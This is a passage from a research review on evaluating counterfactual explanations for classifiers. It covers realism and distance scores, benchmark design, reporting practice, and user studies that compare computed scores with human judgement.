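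### The same images on two pixel scales

Like the oracle score, FID and IM2 depend on how the pixel values are scaled. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1], the generative method's FID on the same MNIST images fell from 90.7 to 37.9, and its IM2 (×100) rose from 0.17 to 1.47.

The best method on each score was the same on both scales, but comparing scores across scales can mislead. The prototype method had a worse IM2 than the generative method on each scale, yet its 0.53 on the first scale looks better than the generative method's 1.47 on the second. Two published papers that used different scales report IM2 values that differ by about a factor of ten.

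Part of the effect follows from the formula, because IM2 divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values. A black pixel adds nothing to that sum if black is 0, but adds 0.5 if black is −0.5. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, so the denominator is several times larger on the second scale and the score is correspondingly lower.

The choice of random starting weights mattered less. When Hvilshøj and colleagues retrained the scoring networks ten times, the differences between methods on IM1, IM2 and the oracle score remained statistically significant. All ten networks had the same architecture, so the differences might not hold with another one.

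### The minimal set of 2023

Väth and colleagues proposed validity, oracle target accuracy, LPIPS and FID as a minimal set of scores. They dropped the share of images that stay in the original class, because a reasonably tuned method should seldom fail that way, and pixel distances, because these match human perception poorly. They kept FID because it was the only realism score on their list. They considered diversity important, but measuring it would have taken too much computation, since each extra counterfactual meant running the diffusion model again and their study already required 92,400 images.

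One of their experiments shows why all four scores are needed. Normally, the robust classifier's gradients steer the generator, staying within 30 degrees of the explained model's gradients. In this experiment, the researchers removed the robust classifier and let the explained model guide the generator alone. The results below are for AlexNet, an older image classifier. The second classifier is ConvNeXt, a more accurate network that had no part in generating the images.

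| Score | With the robust classifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 99% | 98% |
| Oracle target accuracy | 38% | 8% |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| FID (lower is better) | 1.16 | 1.04 |

Without the robust classifier, ConvNeXt assigned almost none of the images to the target class, which suggests that most of the flips were adversarial. Validity hardly changed, and LPIPS improved. FID also improved slightly, but the change was small compared with its variation between classes, and FID got worse for some of the other networks. Someone using only these three scores would have preferred the worse set of images.

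LPIPS was also misleading across the explained models, because a convincing change of class requires a visible edit, which LPIPS penalises. The best score, 0.26, went to the untrained control network, for which no prediction reached the target class, and the worst, 0.38, went to the robust classifier, whose counterfactuals the other trained networks put in the target class 66 to 76 per cent of the time.

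### Whether the scores agree with one another

*Looking in the mirror* compares its method, Mirror-CFE, with five others on images of digits, clothing and blood cells. It reports strong positive correlations among $L_1$ distance, LPIPS and FID, and negative correlations between these scores and validity, but gives no coefficients. An evaluator would need only one of the three scores if they always ranked methods in the same order, and the paper's description suggests they come close to doing so.

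The table shows rank correlations between the scores, calculated from the paper's reported averages. Each correlation covers seven entries from six methods, because Mirror-CFE appears in two versions. A value of 1 means that two scores put the entries in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Pair of scores | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ and LPIPS | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
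| $L_1$ and FID | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| LPIPS and FID | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Seven entries give only rough estimates, but the claim of strong correlation fits the clothing images well and the other two datasets much less well, particularly for $L_1$. LPIPS and FID agree more consistently, perhaps because both compare features from a network.

The conflict with validity is easier to see. On digits, REVISE had the best $L_1$ and FID of all the methods but reached the target class only 2 per cent of the time. CEM, an older search method, had the best LPIPS but a validity of only 3 per cent. The researchers suspect that adversarial changes explain such good scores, but so few predictions flipped that many of the images may have changed too little to affect the classifier.

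A variant of Mirror-CFE gives a cleaner comparison, because the images and the classifier were the same. On faces, the researchers disabled the module that edits fine detail before it passes from the classifier to the generator. Validity fell from 94 to 3 per cent, which means the method had practically stopped working, but $L_1$ improved from 0.08 to 0.07, LPIPS from 0.05 to 0.02 and FID from 9.0 to 4.2.

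The comparison also included PGD, a standard adversarial attack, so it also tests the paper's blurring check for adversarial flips. After blurring, PGD's validity fell from 100 to 74 per cent on digits and to 88 per cent on clothing, but stayed at 99 per cent on blood cells, where the check would have missed the attack. Blurring also raised REVISE's validity on blood cells from 11 to 37 per cent. Evidently, blurring alone can push some images into the target class, so evaluators who use this check should also blur the original images and count how many change class.

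In a more recent comparison, no method was best on every measure. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested their method, CLEAR, against ten other methods and variants on a smile classifier. CLEAR had the best FID, split FID and flip rate. A different method led on each of three other measures: the number of attributes changed, the correlation difference and COUT. Six methods had a perfect score for face verification.

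The scores also conflict in Zeng and colleagues' tests of CLEAR's components. In one variant, the explained model received the whole generated image instead of only the region being edited. This variant had the highest COUT of all, 0.73 against 0.65 for the full method, and the same flip rate of 99.6 per cent. But its FID was more than four times as high, and it changed 3.07 attributes per face instead of 1.30. In another test, adding the step that copies original pixels back outside the edited region lowered FID from 3.52 to 2.18 without changing the flip rate. The step also reduced the error outside that region to zero, which the researchers acknowledge is guaranteed by construction.

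### A benchmark without FID, LPIPS or distance

The same month, Bender, Kunz and colleagues published a benchmark that leaves out FID, LPIPS, face verification and pixel distance. Besides objecting to proximity scores, they reject FID because it can only score whole sets of images. They tested six methods on the synthetic squares, on a blond-hair classifier for CelebA faces and on tissue images. The models being explained were trained on data in which a shortcut matched the label at least 98 per cent of the time.

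The benchmark keeps the non-adversarial rate, the non-adversarial flip rate and sparsity, and adds scores for diversity and unbiasedness. It also measures speed and Gain, which is how much the explanations help repair the model. Sparsity, diversity and unbiasedness all use the same network, the "oracle encoder", which gives each image one number for the feature that should decide the class and one for the shortcut. For faces, for example, these features are blondness and maleness.

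Diversity compares two counterfactuals made from the same original. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the encoder's two numbers, then

$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

If one counterfactual changes only hair colour and the other only sex, the score is 1. If both change the same features in the same proportions, it is 0, even if one edit is much stronger. This is stricter than the pairwise LPIPS that Väth and colleagues suggest, under which a new background would count as diversity. It is also stricter than *Looking in the mirror*, which counts images at different confidence levels as diverse. But the cosine ignores the size of the changes, so two edits too faint to see can get a perfect score. The average also covers only the originals for which both attempts flipped the prediction.

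Unbiasedness is meant to show whether the counterfactuals change the feature that the model relies on most. The evaluator first takes images on which the two features point to different classes, such as blond men, and finds the feature that the prediction follows more often. Call this dominant feature $m^*$, the other one $m^-$, and the share of predictions that follow the dominant feature $\nu$. Then

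$$r = \frac{1}{\nu}\, P\left(|\Delta|_{m^*} \geq |\Delta|_{m^-}\right), \qquad \text{Unbiasedness} = e^{-|\ln r|}$$

The probability $P$ is the share of counterfactuals that change the dominant feature at least as much as the other one. The exponential equals the smaller of $r$ and $1/r$. If the model follows sex rather than hair colour in 80 per cent of the conflicts, a method that mainly changes sex in 80 per cent of its counterfactuals scores 1. A method that does so in 40 per cent scores 0.5, and one that always does so scores 0.8.

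This formula compares two proportions and doesn't check individual images, so a method could change sex in the right share of faces but choose the wrong faces, and still score 1. A high value can mean very little. On the tissue images, ACE had the best unbiasedness, 93.9 per cent, although the second classifier repeated only a third of its flips.

DAE edits an image along a single direction, and FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. SCE is the method from Bender and colleagues' 2025 paper, and DiDAE is the new method. The results for the blond-hair classifier, in per cent, were as follows.

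| Method | Runs | Non-adversarial flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 4 | 53.6 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| DiME | 1 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 47.4 |
| ACE | 1 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 46.7 |
| FastDiME | 4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| SCE | 1 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| DiDAE | 4 | 58.9 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 61.1 |

SCE did clearly better than DiDAE on the two scores that test whether flips transfer, even though it added masks and textures to faces in the random sample. In the same sample, DiDAE's images nearly always showed the intended change of hair colour or sex, even when the prediction stayed the same. The scores did penalise DiME and ACE, which flipped the prediction for most faces through faint changes that usually didn't change the second classifier's prediction. SCE's patterns affected both classifiers, and its design may contribute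 to this. Zeid and Bender say that SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the explained model, and the benchmark's second classifier is also a copy of that model.

These results call for caution because the researchers were evaluating their own method, ran the competing ones with default settings, and judged the sample themselves, knowing which method had made each picture. SCE had only one run on the faces because each run takes days. More runs would probably not reverse its large lead on the flip rate, since DiDAE's four runs varied by little more than one percentage point. But the order on unbiasedness could easily change, since SCE scored 77.9 per cent and DiDAE scored 72.3 with a standard deviation of 9.3.

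The CelebA encoder also favours DiDAE, because both rely on the same annotations. For this test DiDAE had two editing directions, blond hair and maleness, and the encoder measures the same two attributes, so a high diversity score was almost guaranteed. On the tissue images, where DiDAE found its directions without annotations, its diversity was 7.9 per cent. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast is a reason to treat the 71.8 per cent on CelebA with caution.

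### Rules for running and reporting an evaluation

Every method should explain the same model, start from the same originals and aim for the same target classes, which are easy to overlook. Väth and colleagues first paired similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard, and then unrelated ones, such as cheetah and guacamole. On one accurate network, the same method's validity fell from 90 to about 55 per cent. An evaluator should choose the class pairs before seeing any results and report those pairs.

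Evaluations need to count failures. On the clothing images, CEM found no counterfactual for 46 per cent of the originals. Comparing only the originals on which every method succeeded may leave very few images. A joint success rate avoids this problem by measuring the share of *all* originals for which the counterfactual passes every check, for example that it flips the prediction, that the second classifier agrees and that only the intended feature changed. Separate averages cannot replace it, because if 60 of 100 originals pass one check and 60 pass another, anywhere from 20 to 60 could pass both.

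Preprocessing should be identical for all methods and described in full, including the pixel range, the resolution and the exact networks used for each score. It is safest to save every counterfactual as an ordinary image file and compute all the scores from the files. Saving rounds the pixel values, which can undo a very faint adversarial change, and viewers see only the rounded version. Publishing the files also lets others recompute the scores. Hvilshøj and colleagues published their counterfactuals, code and scoring networks.

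An evaluation needs several runs with different random seeds, because a confidence interval over images doesn't measure how much a result depends on one trained classifier or one run of the generator. On the synthetic squares, SCE's diversity averaged 73 per cent over four runs, with a standard deviation of 42. Three runs near 98 per cent and one near zero would produce almost exactly those figures. In that case, a single run could have made the method look either excellent or useless. Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the whole process, including training the explained model, wherever that was feasible. If a method is too slow for that, the paper should state the number of runs and not rank methods on small differences.

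Papers should draw their example images at random, publish the seed, and show every attempt. Bender, Kunz and colleagues show all sixteen of their random originals in the appendix, and four in the main text that they chose because DiDAE's edits had succeeded on them. Sixteen images are enough to notice common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects a tenth of a method's images has about an 81 per cent chance of appearing at least once in sixteen, and one that affects a twentieth has a 56 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer fault requires 59 images. Whoever judges the sample should not know which method made each image.

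Evaluators should use more than one score and test how each one behaves on their dataset. They can do this by scoring a few control sets that contain no useful explanation: unaltered originals, images from an adversarial attack, and counterfactuals made for an untrained network. If any control set beats the real methods on a score, that score is not enough on its own to rank methods on that dataset.

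## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Computing a score is easier than asking people, but researchers have seldom checked whether people would judge the same counterfactuals in the same way. Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations published by 2021 and found user studies in 36 of them. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people and only 7 compared it with a rival. The proportion of papers with user studies fell as the field grew. Papers from 2024 and 2025 still cite these figures, although they predate most of the diffusion-based methods.

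Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, such as loan applications or patient records. A counterfactual for a table is a short list of changed values, so a viewer can always see what changed. Viewers can miss changes to an image, so findings about tables may not carry over to images.

### Seven scores and 167 people

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared scores with ratings directly in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They trained an XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, on each of three tabular datasets. One classifier labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, another sorts people into seven levels of obesity, and the third predicts heart disease. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method found a valid counterfactual for just under half of the test cases.

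They grouped these counterfactuals by their scores and selected 85, sampling from every group to cover the whole range of scores. For heart disease, the method had produced only 25 valid counterfactuals, and they needed all of them.

Each of the 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals, four from each dataset. A table put the original values next to the altered ones and highlighted the changes. Participants said whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of answers. The five answers tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into an overall rating, although the first question is about the model, not the explanation.

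They compared the ratings with seven scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total change ($L_1$ distance) |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Explained model's probability for the target class, multiplied by a second model's |
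| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the target class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features that changed |

Some of these names are misleading. Diversity here describes a single counterfactual, but papers on images use the word for differences between several counterfactuals of one original. The trust score is a ratio of distances, not a measure of people's trust. A value of 2 means that examples of the nearest other class are twice as far away as examples of the target class.

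Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating. The correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six scores were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations differed by dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had correlations of 0.38 to 0.64 in absolute value with some of the ratings. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness stood out, at 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Diversity's correlations had opposite signs for mushrooms and obesity, so higher diversity went with better ratings on one dataset and worse ratings on the other. To rely on diversity, an evaluator would need to know in advance which kind of dataset she had.

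The direction of all these relationships is unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number is a good rating. The paper interprets the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but it does not mention reversing the scale before computing the correlations. If the researchers did not reverse it, the same numbers would mean that people preferred more and larger changes. The same doubt applies to the trust score.

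Liedeker and colleagues tested whether several scores together could predict human ratings where each one alone fails. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of predictive model, and measured $R^2$ on counterfactuals that the model had not seen. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average rating every time, and a negative value means worse than that.

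The paper shows detailed results for one case, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. A random forest that used three scores did best, with an $R^2$ of 0.33. Adding more scores made the predictions worse, and every linear combination did worse than guessing the average. The 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals. Random forests also did better in this case than in most, with an average $R^2$ of 0.07, compared with −0.47 across all the datasets and ratings.

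With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or an $R^2$ of 0.40, and could easily have missed weaker relationships. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score good enough to replace human judgement would show a strong relationship. That is reasonable, but noise in the ratings also weakens correlations. Participants agreed little with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable. If half the variation in those averages were noise, a score that tracked human judgement perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.7.

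The choice of generator may also have weakened the correlations. The prototype method already keeps counterfactuals close to the original input and steers them towards typical members of the target class, so they may have been too similar for some scores to separate. Because the study used one method to explain tree-based models, it provides no direct evidence about deep networks or images.

### Choosing between two counterfactuals

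People may find it easier to choose between two explanations than to rate one. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two counterfactuals that would have led to approval, and asked which was more acceptable. The workers chose the counterfactual with better proximity in 63.81 per cent of cases and the one with better sparsity in 69.51 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

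These percentages come from pairs that the researchers had selected to be difficult. They wanted to compare ordinary proximity with a version that counts some changes as harder than others:

$$\text{weighted proximity} = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Dividing by each feature's range puts income and credit score on the same scale, and the weight $w_i$ represents how hard feature $i$ is to change. In every pair, one counterfactual was better on ordinary proximity and the other on weighted proximity. Proximity might match people's choices more often on pairs chosen at random.

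The researchers set the weights themselves, and participants chose the option those weights favoured only 36 per cent of the time. The participants' comments suggest this was because they disagreed with the researchers, and with one another, about what was hard to change. When two of them ranked the five features by how willing they would be to change them, one put the loan amount first and the other put it last.

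In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people. In the first interview, each person made 25 choices, each between two counterfactuals. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how strongly someone favours each option from a series of paired choices, and converted the results into weights. In the second interview, participants chose the counterfactual with the better weighted proximity, calculated with their own weights, 80.2 per cent of the time.

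Many people also had limits on the changes they would accept. To find them, the interviewer raised the suggested income step by step until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. A model that combined these limits with personal weights predicted 84.37 per cent of choices. Distance can therefore match people's preferences fairly well, but only after someone has found out how hard each person would find each change. The loan data were synthetic, and the model being explained was a single decision tree.

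Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima used more realistic cases in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to get a better decision from an automated system. The researchers recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Each participant gave real details about their job, education and housing, was told that an AI system had rejected their application, and then rated five suggested routes to approval. The researchers built these routes from other people's profiles. One route had as few changes as possible, one had as little total change as possible, and three were picked at random.

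Participants' willingness to accept a suggestion did not correlate with its distance from their current situation. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest distance and roughly constant beyond that. For most of these suggestions, a distance score would therefore not predict how willing people were to accept or act on them. The study used a hidden rule that rejected everyone instead of a trained model, so it tested the advice and not whether participants understood a model.

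Much of this evidence concerns the effort of making a change, such as finding a better-paid job. That effort is irrelevant to someone looking at an altered photograph, because they don't have to make the change in real life. The narrower lesson for images is that a distance that weights all changes equally may not match what people care about, which may also differ from person to person.

### One change or several

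Sparsity scores favour counterfactuals that change a single feature. Keane and colleagues report that this assumption had little support even before Förster and colleagues varied the number of changes in a series of studies published in 2020. People rated explanations with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. Earlier studies that found counterfactuals helpful had shown only single changes, so they could not have revealed this preference.

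*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from psychology, in which Zemla and colleagues found that people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes. People tended to feel that an event was not fully explained until every obvious cause was mentioned, even if some of the added causes were not real.

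Because people prefer two or three changes, an evaluator has good reason not to treat a sparsity of one as ideal. But that preference is a poor reason to add changes that the model ignores. If a loan model depends only on income, a counterfactual that changes income and education may seem more complete than one that changes income alone, yet it would mislead the applicant about the model.

The number itself doesn't transfer to images. Adding a beard changes thousands of pixels but only one attribute, and a viewer might count one change or also notice that the face looks older. Keane and colleagues expect the best number to differ between tables, text and images.

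### When the closest counterfactual works better

Ratings and choices show what people like, which may not be what helps them. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether people learn more from counterfactuals that resemble real data. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree determined how the pack grew. Only three of the plants affected growth, and the players did not know which.

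After every two rounds, the game showed each player which choices would have produced a better result. One group saw the counterfactual closest to their own choices. The other saw only counterfactuals that occurred in the training data, which the researchers counted as plausible. They expected the second group to do better because it would see more typical examples.

Instead, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end of the 12 rounds, and the difference between the groups was significant in the last two rounds. Yet the groups gave similar answers when asked how helpful and usable the feedback was, and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. The analysis covers 74 people, after the researchers excluded 26 for careless or very fast answers.

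Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility did not help players who did not know what a typical alien diet looked like. The closest counterfactual also differed less from the player's own choice, which probably made the two easier to compare.

Neither explanation applies well to photographs. People know what faces look like, so they can notice an implausible one. The closest counterfactual for an image network is also often adversarial, with a change too faint to see, whereas players could see every change in the game as a number of leaves. The experiment therefore leaves open whether realism is necessary for images, but it shows that a constraint can improve a realism score while making the counterfactuals less useful to the people who receive them.

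### Predicting human ratings

If existing scores are poor substitutes for human judgement, a model trained on human ratings might be a better one. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected ratings to train such a model. Their dataset, CounterEval, contains 30 written scenarios about tabular data. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education earns less than average and is told that she would earn more with a bachelor's degree. They based the scenarios on the output of real counterfactual methods and altered some of it so that the scenarios ranged from good to bad.

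The researchers recruited 206 people, of whom 196 passed the quality checks. Each person rated every scenario for overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust (the belief that the suggested changes would work), understandability, fairness and complexity. The researchers averaged the ratings, sorted the averages into low, medium and high, and asked language models to predict the category.

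Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Without any training on the ratings, the best language model, GPT-4, was right 63 per cent of the time. After training on part of the data, the best model was right 81 per cent of the time on completely new scenarios. The best result was 85 per cent when the training data included the same scenarios, paired with ratings of other qualities. Ratings of different qualities are strongly correlated, so the training data contained part of the answer.

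Its accuracy on new scenarios varied from one quality to another:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Understandability | 92% | 100% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |

These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only six scenarios, averaged over four runs. The perfect result for understandability is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had worded all the scenarios clearly, so the ratings varied little and were easy to guess. Training on 24 scenarios did not improve the model's predictions of trust, which require knowing whether people will believe that a change would work. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, particularly without training.

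Individual people's judgements also differ from the average. When Domnich and colleagues trained a language model on one participant's answers at a time, it reached 87 to 90 per cent accuracy for three people but only 66 per cent for a fourth. They also warn that if developers optimise explanations for such a model's ratings, the ratings may rise without the explanations becoming more useful to people.

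Domnich and colleagues (2025) used the same data to predict each person's satisfaction from their seven other ratings. A simple linear model reached an $R^2$ of 0.72 on new scenarios. Feasibility and trust mattered most. An extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 6. Without those two ratings, $R^2$ was still 0.58.

This result is not comparable with Liedeker and colleagues' far weaker one, because they predicted ratings from computed scores, whereas Domnich and colleagues predicted them from other ratings the same person gave the same scenario. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. The questions also overlap. Satisfaction meant that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", which is close to believing that the changes would work. The result helps to show what people value in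 advice, but an evaluator would still have to ask people for the ratings.

Language models may also help to estimate how hard different changes would be for people. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, used them in place of human labellers. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best in their tests, but only with the additional labels from language models. Choudhury and colleagues needed 25 choices from each person to fit such a model, so artificial labels could save a lot of work. But the labels are only as good as their match with real people's choices, and Choudhury and colleagues' first set of weights failed badly even though it was a reasonable guess.

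These predictions all concern written descriptions of tabular cases. A language model that can judge whether a pay rise is feasible may not be able to tell whether a viewer would notice a change to a face. Feasibility was also one of the two qualities that mattered most, and it has no obvious meaning for a counterfactual image that nobody has to act on.

### How people edit images themselves

Earlier image studies, most of them small, showed people finished explanations and measured how well they understood the model or how satisfied they were. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) instead had people make counterfactuals and compared them with those produced by four methods.

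Delaney and colleagues trained one network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and another on QuickDraw doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. They randomly chose 50 digits and 30 doodles that the networks had misclassified. Participants saw each image with its correct label and the network's wrong one, then drew or erased pixels until they thought the network would label it correctly. For example, they might edit a 5 that the network had labelled as a 3.

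Forty-two computer science students edited the digits and, in a pilot study, five people edited the doodles. Half of the digit group was also asked to make the smallest change that would work, to test whether people would then behave like the standard methods.

Direct search, CEM, the prototype method and the generator-based REVISE produced counterfactuals for the same images, with the correct label as the target class. The researchers averaged all the participants' edits of each original image into one human image.

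People changed the digits much more than most of the methods did. Direct search, CEM and the prototype method all had significantly lower $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances than the human edits. REVISE had a higher $L_1$ distance than the human edits and about the same $L_2$. Students asked for the smallest possible change edited less than the other students, but still more than the methods that minimise distance. The results for the doodles were broadly the same.

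Averaging the edits probably made the comparison understate how much each person changed the original, which strengthens this result. The average of many edits cannot be farther from the original than the individual edits are on average, and it is usually closer.

People and the methods also made different kinds of changes. When one network labelled a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that returned an image changed a few pixels that a viewer would hardly notice. REVISE found no counterfactual for that drawing and failed on many other doodles. People also completed an unfinished drawing of a pizza.

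The researchers also measured how typical each counterfactual was of its class. For one measure, they ran each image through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and recorded the network's average confidence and how much it varied. For another, they trained a simple classifier on the counterfactuals and tested it on real images. They expressed its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a classifier trained on 50 well-chosen real digits, and called this percentage substitutability. The local outlier score compares the density of the data around an image with the density around its neighbours.

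The table shows the results for digits and then for doodles. Higher is better for confidence, the outlier score and substitutability, and lower is better for variation and IM1.

| Measure | People | Direct search | CEM | Prototype method | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Variation | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
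| IM1 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
| Outlier score | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Substitutability | 50.1 / 56.0 | 42.7 / 41.3 | 43.2 / 41.5 | 49.3 / 45.9 | 45.8 / 49.4 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that human counterfactuals are much more representative of the target class than those the methods generate. The clearest support is the network's confidence, which was far higher for the human edits on both datasets. The other measures are more mixed. On digits, the human edits beat the prototype method on substitutability by less than one point. REVISE had by far the best outlier score on both datasets, and the best IM1 on doodles. IM1 scores barely differed on digits, as Hvilshøj and colleagues had found with more complex images.

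REVISE had the least variation on doodles too, but the network's confidence there was consistently low, averaging only 0.16, so the low variation is little evidence that the examples were good.

The final measure compares each counterfactual with prototypes, which are real images chosen to represent the target class. It asks whether the two images would change the network in the same way if it were trained on them. If $\nabla_\theta \ell(a)$ is the change in the network's weights $\theta$ that would most increase its error $\ell$ on image $a$, the similarity of two images is

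$$\text{Grad-Cos}(a, b) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(a) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(b)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(a) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(b) \rVert}$$

By this measure, the human edits on both datasets were closer to the prototypes than the counterfactuals from any of the four methods. The averaging may have helped, since an average of 42 attempts at a 5 could be more typical than most individual attempts.

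If the human edits are the standard, ranking methods by pixel distance favours the wrong ones, because the images with the lowest distances look least like what people draw. This supports Bender and colleagues' view that a clear change explains more than the smallest one. But REVISE, whose distances were closest to those of the human edits, had the lowest confidence of all, so larger changes alone do not produce human-like counterfactuals.

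Whether the human edits should be the standard is less certain. Participants produced counterfactuals but never chose between theirs and the machines'. A person may draw a complete new 5 and still learn more from seeing the one stroke that changed the network's answer. The task also encouraged typical examples, because every original was a badly drawn or ambiguous member of the class participants had to restore it to. Someone asked to turn a clear 5 into a 3 might edit it differently.

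The participants also knew nothing about how the network worked. They added rotor blades because helicopters have them, whether or not the network used them to classify the image. If they had edited images for the network that classifies small squares by background brightness, they would presumably have changed the square, since it defines the class. A method that imitated them would have hidden the shortcut. Human edits can show what kind of change people find natural, but not whether a counterfactual is faithful to the model.

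## Designing a study of what people learn about the model

To measure what people learn about a model, researchers have to ask them questions about it that have right answers, and compare how well they answer with and without counterfactuals. People can like an explanation, or edit an image much as an explanation method would, and still be wrong about what the model does.

### The task

Rating explanations is the easiest task to set up. In one online survey, 12 radiology residents saw six chest X-rays, each with a classifier's prediction of whether the heart was enlarged. They rated their understanding of how the classifier made its prediction, first without an explanation and then with a heatmap of important regions and two kinds of counterfactual video. Of these, only one kind of video got significantly higher ratings than no explanation.

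Ratings can show that an explanation is confusing, as when the residents often complained that they couldn't see any change in the other kind of video. But high ratings are weak evidence that people understand the network. In 23 of the 72 responses given without an explanation, residents either felt they understood the verdict because it was correct, or assumed that the system reasoned as they did, for instance by comparing the widths of the heart and chest. A network that relied on a shortcut could have received the same ratings. Computed scores can't confirm the ratings either, since Liedeker and colleagues found little agreement between the two.

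Another task is to name the attribute that changed. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, had radiologists identify the features that differed in counterfactual chest X-rays. This tests whether people can see and name the change, which they usually can't with an adversarial example, but not whether the model relies on the named feature. People could name a beard that the generator added even if the classifier ignored it.

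Predicting the model's output is more demanding. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and asked online workers, few of whom had any experience in health care, to predict the network's diagnosis for 12 images. Some workers saw counterfactuals, and others saw either LIME or LRP heatmaps. The counterfactual group's predictions were far more accurate, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

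The set-up may explain part of that advantage, because participants saw the explanation for the very image they had to predict. The counterfactual was meant to show the opposite diagnosis, so if the lungs grew cloudier as a participant moved the slider towards it, the network had probably called the original healthy. Participants could work this out without learning anything about how the network treats other X-rays. A safer design shows people the explanations first and then tests them on new cases without explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study with tabular data, included a stage like this. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range of alternative values for a feature significantly improved understanding, but ordinary counterfactuals, which give only one, did not.

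The choice of test images matters too. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time, participants who can do its task themselves can predict 95 per cent of its outputs just by giving the correct answer. Mertes and colleagues prevented this by choosing equal numbers of images that the network had diagnosed correctly and incorrectly, so even a perfect radiologist would have predicted only half of its diagnoses. They had also noticed in a pilot study that people projected their own reasoning onto the network, so in the main study they asked each participant for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the network's.

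In the most direct task, participants identify which features the model uses. Huber and colleagues tested this with three programs that play Pacman, each trained with different rewards. For each program, participants saw five game screens with the moves it chose, then picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, such as ghosts or power pills. They scored a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one. People who also saw counterfactual screens scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.80 for those who saw only the original screens and moves. The counterfactual screens helped even though they led the program to choose the intended move only 46 to 59 per cent of the time.

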